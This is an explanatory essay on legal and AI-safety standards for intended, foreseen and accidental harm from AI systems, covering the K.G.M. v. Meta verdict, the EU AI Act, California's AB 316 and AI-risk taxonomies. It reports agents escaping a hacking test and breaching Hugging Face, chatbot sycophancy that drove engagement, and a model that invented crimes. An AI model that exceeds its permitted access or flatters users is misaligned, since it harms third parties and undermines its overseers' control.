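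This shows that OpenAI was willing, at least for a while, to accept the remaining flattery in exchange for the improvements. It does not show that OpenAI wanted GG to flatter people. As far as anyone has reported, OpenAI would gladly have taken the improvements without the flattery, and GPT-5, the default model it released in August, was less validating. Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate the price per person harmed, as we can for version C.

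Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

Later decisions should be judged separately. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The goal didn't mention flattery, but OpenAI knew by then that flattery could bring people back. If anyone made the model more flattering to reach the goal, the flattery was a means to that goal rather than a side effect.

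### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents hacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) said that it had been trying to measure how good its models were at hacking, and had deliberately left off some of the safeguards it uses for released products. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission about a month before an alert on 27 June, and that the staff who responded to that alert decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp the significance of what the team had seen. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the models' actions "unintended" and "a byproduct" of their attempts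 to solve the test, but accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. "Unintended" seems right, since OpenAI gained nothing from the break-in and would surely have prevented it if it could have done so without giving anything up. Whether it was reckless to keep the test running after the June alert is a separate question, which depends on what the staff who made that decision knew.

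## Choosing a legal standard: intention, knowledge or fault

The video app's company did not intend the sleep problem when it chose version B, but it could still lose a lawsuit over it. Few of the laws that might apply require that anyone wanted the harm. Some require only that the company knew or should have known about the harm, and others only that the product was unsafe. The same facts can therefore lead to different verdicts, and readers need to know which standard a court applied before they infer from a finding of liability, or even malice, what the company's staff were trying to do.

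### "Because of" and "in spite of"

The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection is one of the laws that depend on intention. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Helen Feeney had worked for Massachusetts for 12 years and had passed several exams for better jobs. Each time she ranked below male veterans with lower scores, because the state considered every qualifying veteran before anyone else. Fewer than 2% of the state's veterans were women, according to Encyclopedia.com's entry on the case. A lower court thought the state must have intended the effect on women because it was inevitable.

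The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. It accepted that legislators must have foreseen the effect, and that it would be disingenuous to call it unintended in that sense. But it held that a discriminatory purpose requires the decision-maker to have "selected or reaffirmed" a course of action at least partly "because of" its bad effects on a group, not merely "in spite of" them. Massachusetts wanted to help veterans of either sex. Giving them jobs meant that other applicants lost out, but the state did not need those applicants to be women, and many were men.

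The word "reaffirmed" means that a court can also look at later decisions to keep a policy. A state would fail the test if it adopted a rule innocently, found that the rule excluded women, and then kept it for that reason.

For the video app, the test gives the same result as the formal definitions of intention. The company chose version B because of the late-night viewing and in spite of the sleep problem, so it intended the first but not the second. The company that earned 0.3 units per user from sleeping tablets would be found to have intended the sleep problem, since the test requires only that it acted "at least partly" because of that problem.

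This standard is hard to meet for anyone suing over an algorithm. A claim over the health algorithm that predicted cost would almost certainly have failed, because nobody seems to have chosen cost in order to keep Black patients out of the programme. A company that never checks its system for bias is in an even stronger position, since it can hardly have acted because of an effect it didn't look for.

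### Liability for effects

American employment law offers a second route. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer can be liable for *disparate impact*, which means using a practice that disadvantages a protected group without good enough reason, whatever the employer wanted. (The Constitution has no such rule. The Supreme Court had held in *Washington v. Davis*, three years before *Feeney*, that an unequal effect alone does not make a neutral law unconstitutional.)

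Suppose an employer screens applicants with a trained model that passes 30% of the men and 15% of the women. A rejected woman first has to show that the model causes this difference. The employer then has to show that the model is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If it does, she can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve it as well with less effect on women.

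The last step resembles the choice about version C, where refusing a less harmful version was poor evidence that the video app's company wanted the harm. Under Title VII, such a refusal can help establish liability even if the court draws no conclusion about motive.

The federal government has largely turned against this kind of liability. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to make enforcing it a low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed this liability from its civil rights rules for organisations that receive federal money. Title VII remains in force because only Congress can repeal it, so workers can still bring these claims themselves, but they can expect much less help from the federal government.

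### Ayres and Balkin's objective standards

Laws that depend on a state of mind are also harder to apply when a machine carries out the harmful act. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) raises the case of someone who hands a controversial decision to a model to escape responsibility for it. A court would then have to decide whether to examine the person's mental state or the model's, and by what criteria.

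Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that courts should mostly stop looking for a mental state. They think today's AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a law that requires intention might leave nobody liable once a company replaces its staff with software. They would hold the people who design, maintain and use AI to *objective standards*, which compare what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what they were thinking. Courts would also presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Under both rules, the liability falls on people and companies.

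In one of Ayres and Balkin's examples, someone asks a language model to list a person's crimes, and the model invents several, complete with dates. If the victim is a public figure, American defamation law requires "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. It makes no sense to look for this in a language model. Ayres and Balkin would instead treat the model as a badly designed product and consider whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing the training data, testing the model, filtering its answers and warning users. They would apply ordinary defamation law to a person who writes a prompt to get defamatory material and then publishes it, because that person does have intentions.

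Ayres and Balkin also explain why courts consider people's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the speaker had some awareness of how threatening his messages were. Without that requirement, people who weren't sure where the legal line lay might keep quiet when they had a right to speak. A program does not keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection. They add that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower a person's duty of care.

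Even if a program can't fear being sued, its developer can. A developer facing negligence claims from politicians might train its model to refuse any question about politicians' crimes, including real ones, and everyone who wanted a true answer would lose out. Ayres and Balkin consider listeners' rights, but reply that these would not justify a subjective test for programs that have no subjective intentions. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because courts could still test the designers' state of mind. A law could make a developer liable only if it knew that its model regularly invented crimes and did nothing about it. So a model's lack of intentions isn't enough to show that negligence is the right standard for its makers, and recklessness might well be better for speech about public figures.

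*Acting with AI* (2026) objects on more practical grounds that judging whether an AI's outputs were reasonable takes knowledge of machine learning that most judges and juries lack. It proposes checking the system's structure instead, for example whether an agent has to get confirmation before it commits its user to a payment. The structure would be easier to verify. But juries already judge surgeons and bridge engineers with the help of expert witnesses, and someone would still need expertise to decide which safeguards an agent should have.

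### Gervais and Nay's artificial intent

In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay want to keep the concept of intent and extend it to AI systems. They argue that intent in law has never depended only on what was in someone's head. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he meant it. If courts can find intent in outward behaviour, Gervais and Nay think, they can sometimes find it in an AI system's behaviour without deciding whether the system has a mind.

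They would have courts weigh five factors.

| Factor | What counts towards treating the AI's conduct as intentional |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | It chooses its own strategies without human control at the time |
| Persistence | It keeps pursuing a goal and adapts when something blocks it |
| Reliance | Its designers built it to win people's trust or affection |
| Opacity | Even its designers cannot explain what it did |
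| Setting | It works in a risky field or with vulnerable people such as children |

The same conduct by an AI system might count as intentional in a tort case but not in a criminal one. The humans who developed, deployed or used the system would still be responsible.

Gervais and Nay support the persistence factor with an experiment in which an AI agent had to build a working web server with a login system. They sabotaged the task with missing software, permission errors and corrupted settings. The agent tried other methods, sometimes switching to a different programming language, and in 50 trials it never replaced its goal with another. Courts treat such persistence in a person as a sign of purpose.

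Gervais and Nay seem to refute the objection that their proposal would make AI systems legal persons under another name. They argue that a finding of intent would apply in only one area of law, leave liability with a human or a company, and give the system no rights.

It is harder to see how the proposal can distinguish an intended harm from a side effect. The agent's persistence shows that it was trying to build a server. If it had also slowed down everyone else's computers, its persistence over 50 trials would be no evidence that it was trying to do so. Gervais and Nay write that if makers program a chatbot to maximise session time and it does so by exploiting emotional vulnerabilities, the harm is "not an accident of the algorithm" but the successful execution of the design goal. But the goal was long sessions. A user's breakdown is a separate outcome, which may be foreseeable and inexcusable,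 but the designers may have had a different attitude to it.

It is also odd to count opacity as a sign of intent, because being unable to explain why a system did something doesn't make the act look more deliberate. Opacity is a reason to make the company prove it was careful, or to lower the standard of proof for the victim, which Gervais and Nay also suggest. *Operational Agency* (2026) has a similar weakness, since it treats an AI's objective function as a stand-in for a guilty state of mind. The video app's objective was minutes watched and included nothing about sleep.

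The case that Gervais and Nay examine most closely suggests that courts may not need the extra concept. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot sued its makers, alleging that they had released a product that was foreseeably dangerous to vulnerable children without adequate safeguards. This claim concerned the makers' own conduct, and she did not allege that the chatbot meant to harm her son. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

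### How the EU moved from purpose to effect

European lawmakers have been removing intention from their rules on AI. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed banning AI systems that used subliminal techniques "in order to" distort a person's behaviour in a harmful way. A regulator would have had to show the technique's purpose. The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans certain techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Its preamble adds that the ban can apply even if nobody intended the significant harm.

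The change matters most for systems that learn. In the example of the thumbnails that frightened small children, nobody used them in order to distort anyone's behaviour, so the 2021 wording would probably not have covered them. The final wording could cover them because of their effect alone.

The final ban might still not cover the video app. It applies to subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones, so a company could argue that nobody acted purposefully. The system must also impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. There would also be a long argument about whether recommending very watchable videos at midnight is manipulation at all.

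The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that the ban will prevent harm that builds up over many conversations with a chatbot. A chatbot might reinforce someone's low mood for weeks or months through replies that each seem insignificant. A regulator no longer has to prove what the chatbot was for, but would still have to prove that it caused the harm, which may be just as difficult.

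Other parts of the AI Act do refer to intention. Companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, must assess the dangers of using a system for its *intended purpose*. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents. An investigator can therefore find a system's intended purpose by reading these documents, without asking anyone what they had in mind.

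A provider could try to exploit this by writing a very narrow purpose into the manual. To prevent that, the Act also makes providers consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is any use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. If a company sells software "for ranking applicants, with human review", and busy managers can be expected to skip the review, the company has to plan for that. The duties for high-risk systems start later than the ban on manipulation and would not cover an ordinary video recommender.

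The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further, because a victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court considers foreseeable uses and any ability the product has to keep learning after release. Victims can claim for medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury.

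The victim normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules make it easier to prove a claim about an opaque system, but they don't treat opacity as a kind of intent.

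A defence based on foresight lets a company escape liability if it shows that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The test is what anyone could have known, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. The Commission had also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims bring fault-based claims, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

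### California removes an excuse

California has made a narrower change. Under its law AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, anyone sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used cannot use the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 does not make anyone liable, so the victim still has to prove a claim under some other law. The defendant can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was to blame. The video app's company could not defend itself by saying that the recommender learned on its own to keep people up, but it could argue that no reasonable company would have expected this to damage anyone's sleep. A court would then have to consider whether that was true.

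So AB 316 closes only part of the responsibility gap. It prevents a company from blaming its system, but a victim suing for negligence will still lose if no human was careless. The same victim might win under the EU directive.

The table shows how the video app's company might fare under several standards. The middle column covers the case where the engineer's large survey never reached the people who chose version B, and the last column covers the case where they had read it.

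| What someone has to prove | Survey not seen | Survey seen |
|---|---|---|
| The company acted because of the sleep problem | No | No |
| It was practically certain of the sleep problem | Only if a court pools its employees' knowledge | Yes, if statistical knowledge counts |
| It consciously disregarded the danger | Only if something else had warned them | Probably |
| A reasonable company would have acted differently | Probably | Almost certainly |
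| The app was less safe than people are entitled to expect | Arguable | Equally arguable |

The survey makes no difference in the first row, which is about motive, or in the last, where the company's knowledge is largely irrelevant. Most of the argument over memos and test results is therefore about the rows in between.

### K.G.M. v. Meta

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury had to apply two of these standards. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She sued their owners, Google and Meta, along with TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

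Kaley said that the platforms' design had made her use them compulsively, and that this had contributed to her anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with imagined flaws in one's appearance. She blamed infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay, algorithmic recommendations and beauty filters, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era of Social Media* (2026), a law firm's summary. Only some of these features use a system that learns, but the problem of intention is the same for all of them.

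Kaley sued over design because of Section 230, a federal law from 1996 that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The judge told the jurors to ignore the content Kaley had seen. According to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, she had to prove only that social media was a "substantial factor" in her problems, not the sole cause.

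Her lawyers used the companies' internal documents to show what executives knew. Crowell & Moring report evidence that executives knew about and discussed their products' addictive effects on children, and that the companies deliberately designed them to hook young users. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) describes one document in which YouTube set itself a "Big Hairy Audacious Goal" of more than a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016.

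The YouTube goal shows that the company was trying to increase viewing, which is compatible with believing that viewing is harmless. The discussions of addiction are evidence that people knew about a danger. Together they raise the possibility that compulsive use was a means of increasing viewing. People who can't stop watching watch more, so a company that understood this and designed for it would be using the compulsion to reach its goal. It would be much harder to argue that Kaley's depression was a means, because it didn't increase viewing.

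Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified for a day and denied that Meta designs its platforms to maximise the time people spend on them. Two jurors later told reporters that his testimony "didn't sit well with us" and that he had seemed to change parts of it.

Meta argued that Kaley's troubles came from a turbulent home life, and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. Google said YouTube resembled television more than social media, and that Kaley had averaged about a minute a day on YouTube Shorts, its infinite-scroll feed of short videos. Google's lawyer also pointed to safety features such as parental controls and "quiet hours".

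### What the jurors had to answer

Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) required jurors to decide whether Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming Kaley. They then had to decide whether Meta knew, or should reasonably have known, that Instagram was dangerous or likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way. The remaining liability questions were about whether Meta should have warned users. The court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) contained the same kind of questions about YouTube. None of the liability questions on either form was about whether the company wanted to hurt anyone.

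The jury answered yes to every question about Meta and also found YouTube liable. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges in landmark social media* reported that the jury had found the companies were aware of the possible harm to minors. The jurors may have believed that, but the verdict form put "knew" and "should have known" in the same question, so they could have given the same answer about a company that did not know but should have.

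The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days and split 10 to 2 on negligence, foreseeability and harm. Daily Journal reports that it split 9 to 3, the smallest majority California allows in a civil case, on the damages and how to divide them.

| | Meta (70%) | Google (30%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for harm | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
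| Total | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, but these would make almost no difference to either company's finances. The judge told the jurors that Meta had shareholders' equity of about $217 billion, so its punitive damages were roughly 0.001% of that.

### How a company can be both negligent and malicious

Before it could award punitive damages, the jury also had to decide whether Kaley had proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that each company acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". It answered yes on the *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard than the usual civil one, under which a claim only has to be more likely true than not.

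Under California's civil code, as FindLaw reproduces it, a company can act with malice without wanting to hurt anybody. The code defines malice as either conduct that the defendant intends to cause injury or "despicable conduct" with a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's rights or safety. A company could therefore be both careless and malicious in this legal sense, even though in everyday English a malicious person wants to hurt someone.

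In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), the California Supreme Court held that driving while intoxicated can amount to malice if the driver consciously disregards the probable dangers. A drunk driver is normally trying to get home, and a crash that injured someone would also spoil his plan. He is negligent because a reasonable person would not have driven, and he may also be malicious in the legal sense if he knew the danger and drove anyway.

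Negligence in a civil case means conduct that falls below a reasonable standard, whether or not the person noticed the risk. (The Model Penal Code reserves "negligence" for people who didn't notice, which is partly why the combination in the *K.G.M.* verdict looks so strange.) The two parts of the verdict are therefore consistent. The conduct was unreasonable, and the companies' state of mind made it bad enough to punish.

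Conscious disregard is closest to recklessness in the Model Penal Code. During the argument over punitive damages, Meta's lawyer said the company was not intentionally trying to harm users. The jurors could have agreed with him and still found malice. They could also have relied on oppression or fraud, since the verdict form did not require them to say which of the three they had found. Fortune (2026) explained malice as "highly egregious conduct", which is a better summary than "intent to harm".

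California also limits whose state of mind counts. A company can owe punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent acted with conscious disregard or engaged in other guilty conduct, according to Legalfina's *Section § 3294*. A court can't award them by adding together what many junior employees knew. If only the video app's engineer had read the survey, the company could be negligent without owing punitive damages, but it might well owe them if the board had read the survey and kept version B.

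This division seems sensible. Someone who has lost her health needs compensation whether the company was careless or callous, so negligence is enough for that. Punishment expresses a harsher judgment, so it is reasonable to require stronger proof that someone senior knew what they were doing. But the arrangement has no verdict that distinguishes disregarding a harm from wanting it, and the public is likely to take "malice" to mean that the company wanted the harm.

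### Rulings and settlements since the verdict

Meta and Google asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to set the verdict aside, arguing that Section 230 and the First Amendment protected them. She refused on 9 June 2026. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed Kaley "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared".

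The ruling also indicates which kind of malice the evidence supported. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from a firm on Kaley's side, reports that the judge found enough evidence that Meta had run Instagram with "a willful and conscious disregard" for its young users. She also found substantial evidence that Google's YouTube had put its profits ahead of its concerns about minors' safety. In upholding the verdict, she decided only that a jury could reasonably have reached it.

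Meta and Google both appealed the verdict in July, as ABC News reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta says that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can link it to a single app. Google says that YouTube is a responsibly built streaming service, not a social media site. If they win because Section 230 covers recommendations and autoplay, the ruling will not depend on what their executives knew.

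In August a federal appeals court ruled against Meta and TikTok on a related point in a separate group of more than 3,000 cases. It concluded that Section 230 provides "a defense to liability, not immunity from suit" (Hamit, 2026, *US appeals court dismisses Meta, TikTok appeals in youth social media lawsuits*). The companies cannot use the law to avoid a trial altogether, so they must wait until after a final judgment to raise it again.

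Many of the other cases are ending before a jury verdict. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that Meta settled with both plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles case in October, which left Snap as the only defendant.

The case most directly about intention also ended in a settlement. A group of states had accused Meta of intentionally designing its products to addict children, and wanted $1.4 trillion. The Los Angeles Times' *Is social media addiction real?* (2026) reports that Meta replied that the states' main claims had to fail because social media addiction is not in the standard manual of psychiatric diagnoses. The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (2026) reports that Meta settled with 52 attorneys general in August, several days into the trial. Meta agreed to change Instagram and Facebook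 for teenagers and to pay about $18 billion. That is more than 4,000 times what the *K.G.M.* jury had ordered it to pay. No jury decided whether Meta had intended to addict children.

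## Naming the result: accident, misuse or neither

Whoever records an investigation's findings often has room for only one label. For harm involving AI, the usual choices are "accident" and "misuse". Neither fits the video app's sleep problem if the people who released version B had read the survey. "Accident" sounds wrong because they knew the problem would happen, and so does "misuse", since they weren't trying to cause it.

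Researchers have tried to fill this gap with further categories. Nearly all of them depend on what the developer intended, and they differ in how they classify known side effects.

### What "accident" covered in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines accidents in machine learning as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from poor design. It also describes an accident as a case where a designer had some task in mind, but the system built for it produced "harmful and unexpected results".

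The difference between "unintended" and "unexpected" hardly matters for the problems discussed in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Its main example is an office cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, or covers up a mess so that it can't see it. The designers neither wanted nor expected these results. But the two definitions classify a known side effect differently. The sleep problem was unintended, but anyone who had read the survey would have expected it, so it is an accident only under the definition that uses "unintended".

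Amodei and his co-authors sorted research problems by where the design went wrong, so they didn't need to say who was to blame. They do note that an objective covering only one aspect of the world implicitly expresses indifference to the rest. That indifference is a property of the objective, and the people who wrote it may care a great deal about what it leaves out.

The broad sense of "accident" is still in use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) classes cases where a system does harm by optimising successfully as "accidental catastrophe".

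### Structural risk

By 2019, many analysts divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious motives, and accidents as harm from systems that behave in unintended ways. They thought this division drew too much attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misused the system or the system misbehaved.

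They proposed adding a *structural perspective*, which looks at how a technology changes the incentives people face, and how existing incentives affect the technology. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to make quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising, which helped turn a mostly defensive crisis into an enormous war. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as intended. AI might have a similar effect if it became so good at tracking missiles and submarines that nuclear powers feared losing their ability to retaliate. They would then feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis.

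A risk is *structural* to the extent that it would stay about the same even if one person or organisation behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, for which it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. For the video app, an investigator could check whether people who stopped watching at midnight would have opened a rival's app instead. If so, keeping version A would have protected few of them. This would not change whether the company knew what version B would do.

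### Willful indifference

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) introduces a category that fits known side effects much better. The paper classifies harm to whole societies by asking a series of questions about the technology's creators.

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one group mainly accountable for the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did its creators expect a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected |
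| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected |
| Did they intend harm? | Willful indifference |
| Were they acting for a state? | Criminal weaponization |

If every answer is yes, the result is "state weaponization".

Their fictional example of willful indifference is X-corp, a company whose automated testing shows that it can gain users by getting them to create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy. One of them arranges an outside audit, which finds no fault because nobody can understand the testing system.

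Assuming that 50,000 people are enough for a harm to society, the sleep problem would count as "willful indifference" if the decision-makers had read the survey and as "worse than expected" if they had not. These labels improve on "accident" because they show whether the company knew about the problem.

"Indifference" is a misleading name for some cases in this category. A company that cares about each person's sleep problem as much as losing 100 units a day is not indifferent, even if it cares too little to adopt version C. Robotaxi makers who expect some deaths, but expect to prevent many more, could fall into the same category as X-corp. The labels for intended harm are even cruder. A company that ruined people's sleep to sell them tablets would be grouped with terrorists under "criminal weaponization".

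Critch and Russell first ask whether a single group is accountable for an outcome, because they doubt that there is always a creator's intention behind it. For example, no single firm built the combination of trading algorithms that caused the "flash crash" of 2010. Algorithms from many firms, each with its own objective, interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes.

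### Google DeepMind's four areas

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, use four areas of risk.

| Area | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | It gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong |
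| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing it, and the developer did not intend the harm | It overloads a power line that needed maintenance |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems interact, and changing one of them would not have prevented the harm | People gradually hand over political and economic decisions to AI |

The sleep problem has no clear place here. No user asked for it, so it isn't misuse. Shah and his co-authors explain misalignment as harm that arises for reasons, inside the system or its training, that the designers would not endorse. In this case the reason was a reward for minutes watched, which the designers chose and would presumably defend. Mistakes involve only a short series of outputs, whereas bad sleep develops over many nights. Structural risk doesn't fit either, because the company could have prevented the problem by keeping version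 A. (Elsewhere the paper describes structural risks as harms that nobody intends and that develop slowly, which does fit.)

The categories of accident and misuse also leave out harm that developers intend. If a company built a chatbot to defraud pensioners and its customers used it for that, they would be using it as the developer intended.

Shah and colleagues say that their areas overlap and don't cover everything. They grouped harms that need similar precautions, which is a sensible way to divide work in a safety team but much less useful for recording who was at fault. The next table compares where the sleep problem would go under each scheme.

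| Scheme | Decision-makers had not read the survey | Decision-makers had read it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, "unintended" | Accident | Accident |
| Amodei and colleagues, "unexpected" | Accident | Not an accident |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Arguably neither | Arguably misuse |
| Critch and Russell | Worse than expected | Willful indifference |
| Shah and colleagues | No clear place | No clear place |

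The entries for Zwetsloot and Dafoe are doubtful because the recommender got people to watch for longer, as its designers wanted, so it is hard to call the result an accident in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. Whether it was misuse depends on how broadly one defines unethical use of AI.

### "A known side-effect is not an accident"

Krueger's 2023 post, under which he and Byrnes discussed whether intentions are incomplete specifications, was mainly an attack on dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. He objects more to the dichotomy than to the two words, but he thinks both words can mislead. In his view, calling an AI catastrophe an accident excuses the people who built the system. "They should have known better," he writes. "Some of them almost certainly did." He thinks the word suggests an effect nobody could have predicted, when the risk was painfully obvious and people didn't take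 it seriously enough.

He thinks "misuse" is wrong in the opposite way, because it suggests a villain. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, he says, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of destroying it for a large personal benefit. He summarized his objection in the comments: "A known side-effect is not an accident."

Byrnes replied that people get blamed for accidents all the time. For him, an accident is a bad result that the people responsible didn't want. If someone's friends dare him to drive for 20 seconds with his eyes closed, and he drives through the front door of an IKEA, it is natural to say he did so accidentally, and nobody would take that as a defence of his driving. President Carter's commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant also assigned plenty of blame.

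He also thinks we need some way to express this. When he tells newcomers that AI might kill everyone, they tend to assume he means that someone would use it to do so, and to keep assuming this no matter how often he corrects them. Rob Bensinger, another participant, agreed that the contrast between harm developers intended and harm they didn't is natural, even if the terminology isn't ideal.

Bensinger objected to "accident" because it sounds minor, like breaking a plate. A commenter suggested "recklessness" or "gross negligence" instead. Bensinger replied that AI researchers who don't feel reckless at work would conclude that the warning didn't apply to them.

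Two other AI safety researchers said that engineers already associate the word "accident" with blame. John Wentworth thinks of an accident as a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated". Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. If anything, he thought, "structural" excuses everyone, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger called this a good point. But Shah accepted that "accident" suggests a lack of blame when people aren't talking about a released product or technology.

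Even people who study crashes use the word "accident" differently. One commenter reported that road safety specialists are giving it up because it sounds like an excuse, while another said that aviation specialists use it for any unplanned and undesired loss. Byrnes and one of his critics discussed a child who breaks a vase and says it was an accident. The child means that it wasn't deliberate, and probably hopes to get into less trouble. A parent who answers "you should have been more careful" accepts that it wasn't deliberate but still blames the child.

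Byrnes seems right that "accident" can be compatible with blame. Krueger seems right that many listeners will hear an excuse, and a company describing its own disaster will know this. They disagree less about the facts than their slogans suggest, because Krueger is distinguishing results by whether people *foresaw* them and Byrnes by whether people *wanted* them. They can both be right about a known side effect, which people foresaw but didn't want. Krueger came close to saying this when he asked Bensinger whether "intend" meant seeking an outcome or merely knowing about it. He added that "unintentional" would probably be a better word in most cases.

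### The argument underneath the words

Byrnes suspected that part of the disagreement was not about vocabulary, and proposed a thought experiment to test this. If a browser extension replaced "accident" everywhere with a phrase meaning an incident that the people who ran the AGI's code did not specifically intend and desire, would Krueger still object to what people were writing?

Krueger said he would, because the longer phrase still assumes that there is one AGI with one set of people behind it. He thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He expects developers to release systems recklessly, without properly accounting for the harm to everyone else, because competition rewards them for it. Byrnes was mostly thinking about a single team that wants to build an AGI safely and loses control of it.

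This difference affects what people should do. Byrnes wants a technical plan, or "manual", for building AGI without a catastrophe that nobody wanted. Krueger thinks writing one is an incredibly ambitious goal, and that "never build AGI" would be significantly easier to coordinate around than "don't build it until it's safe". Byrnes doubts anyone can put AGI off forever, so he expects people to need the manual at some point. The two could agree on a definition of "accident" and still disagree about this. They did agree that "accident or misuse" is a bad way to divide existential risk.

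The same two arguments can get mixed up in an ordinary case. If the video app's company says it harmed people's sleep by accident, an investigator can check the claim against memos and test results. If it says competition left it no choice, the relevant evidence is what its rivals did and how many users it would have lost.

### Ngo's misaligned coalitions

In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) argues for dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. People now use AI systems mostly as tools, but as the systems become agents, someone who wants to misuse one will tell it to do something by itself. After that first step, events will look much the same as if the AI had set out to do it unprompted.

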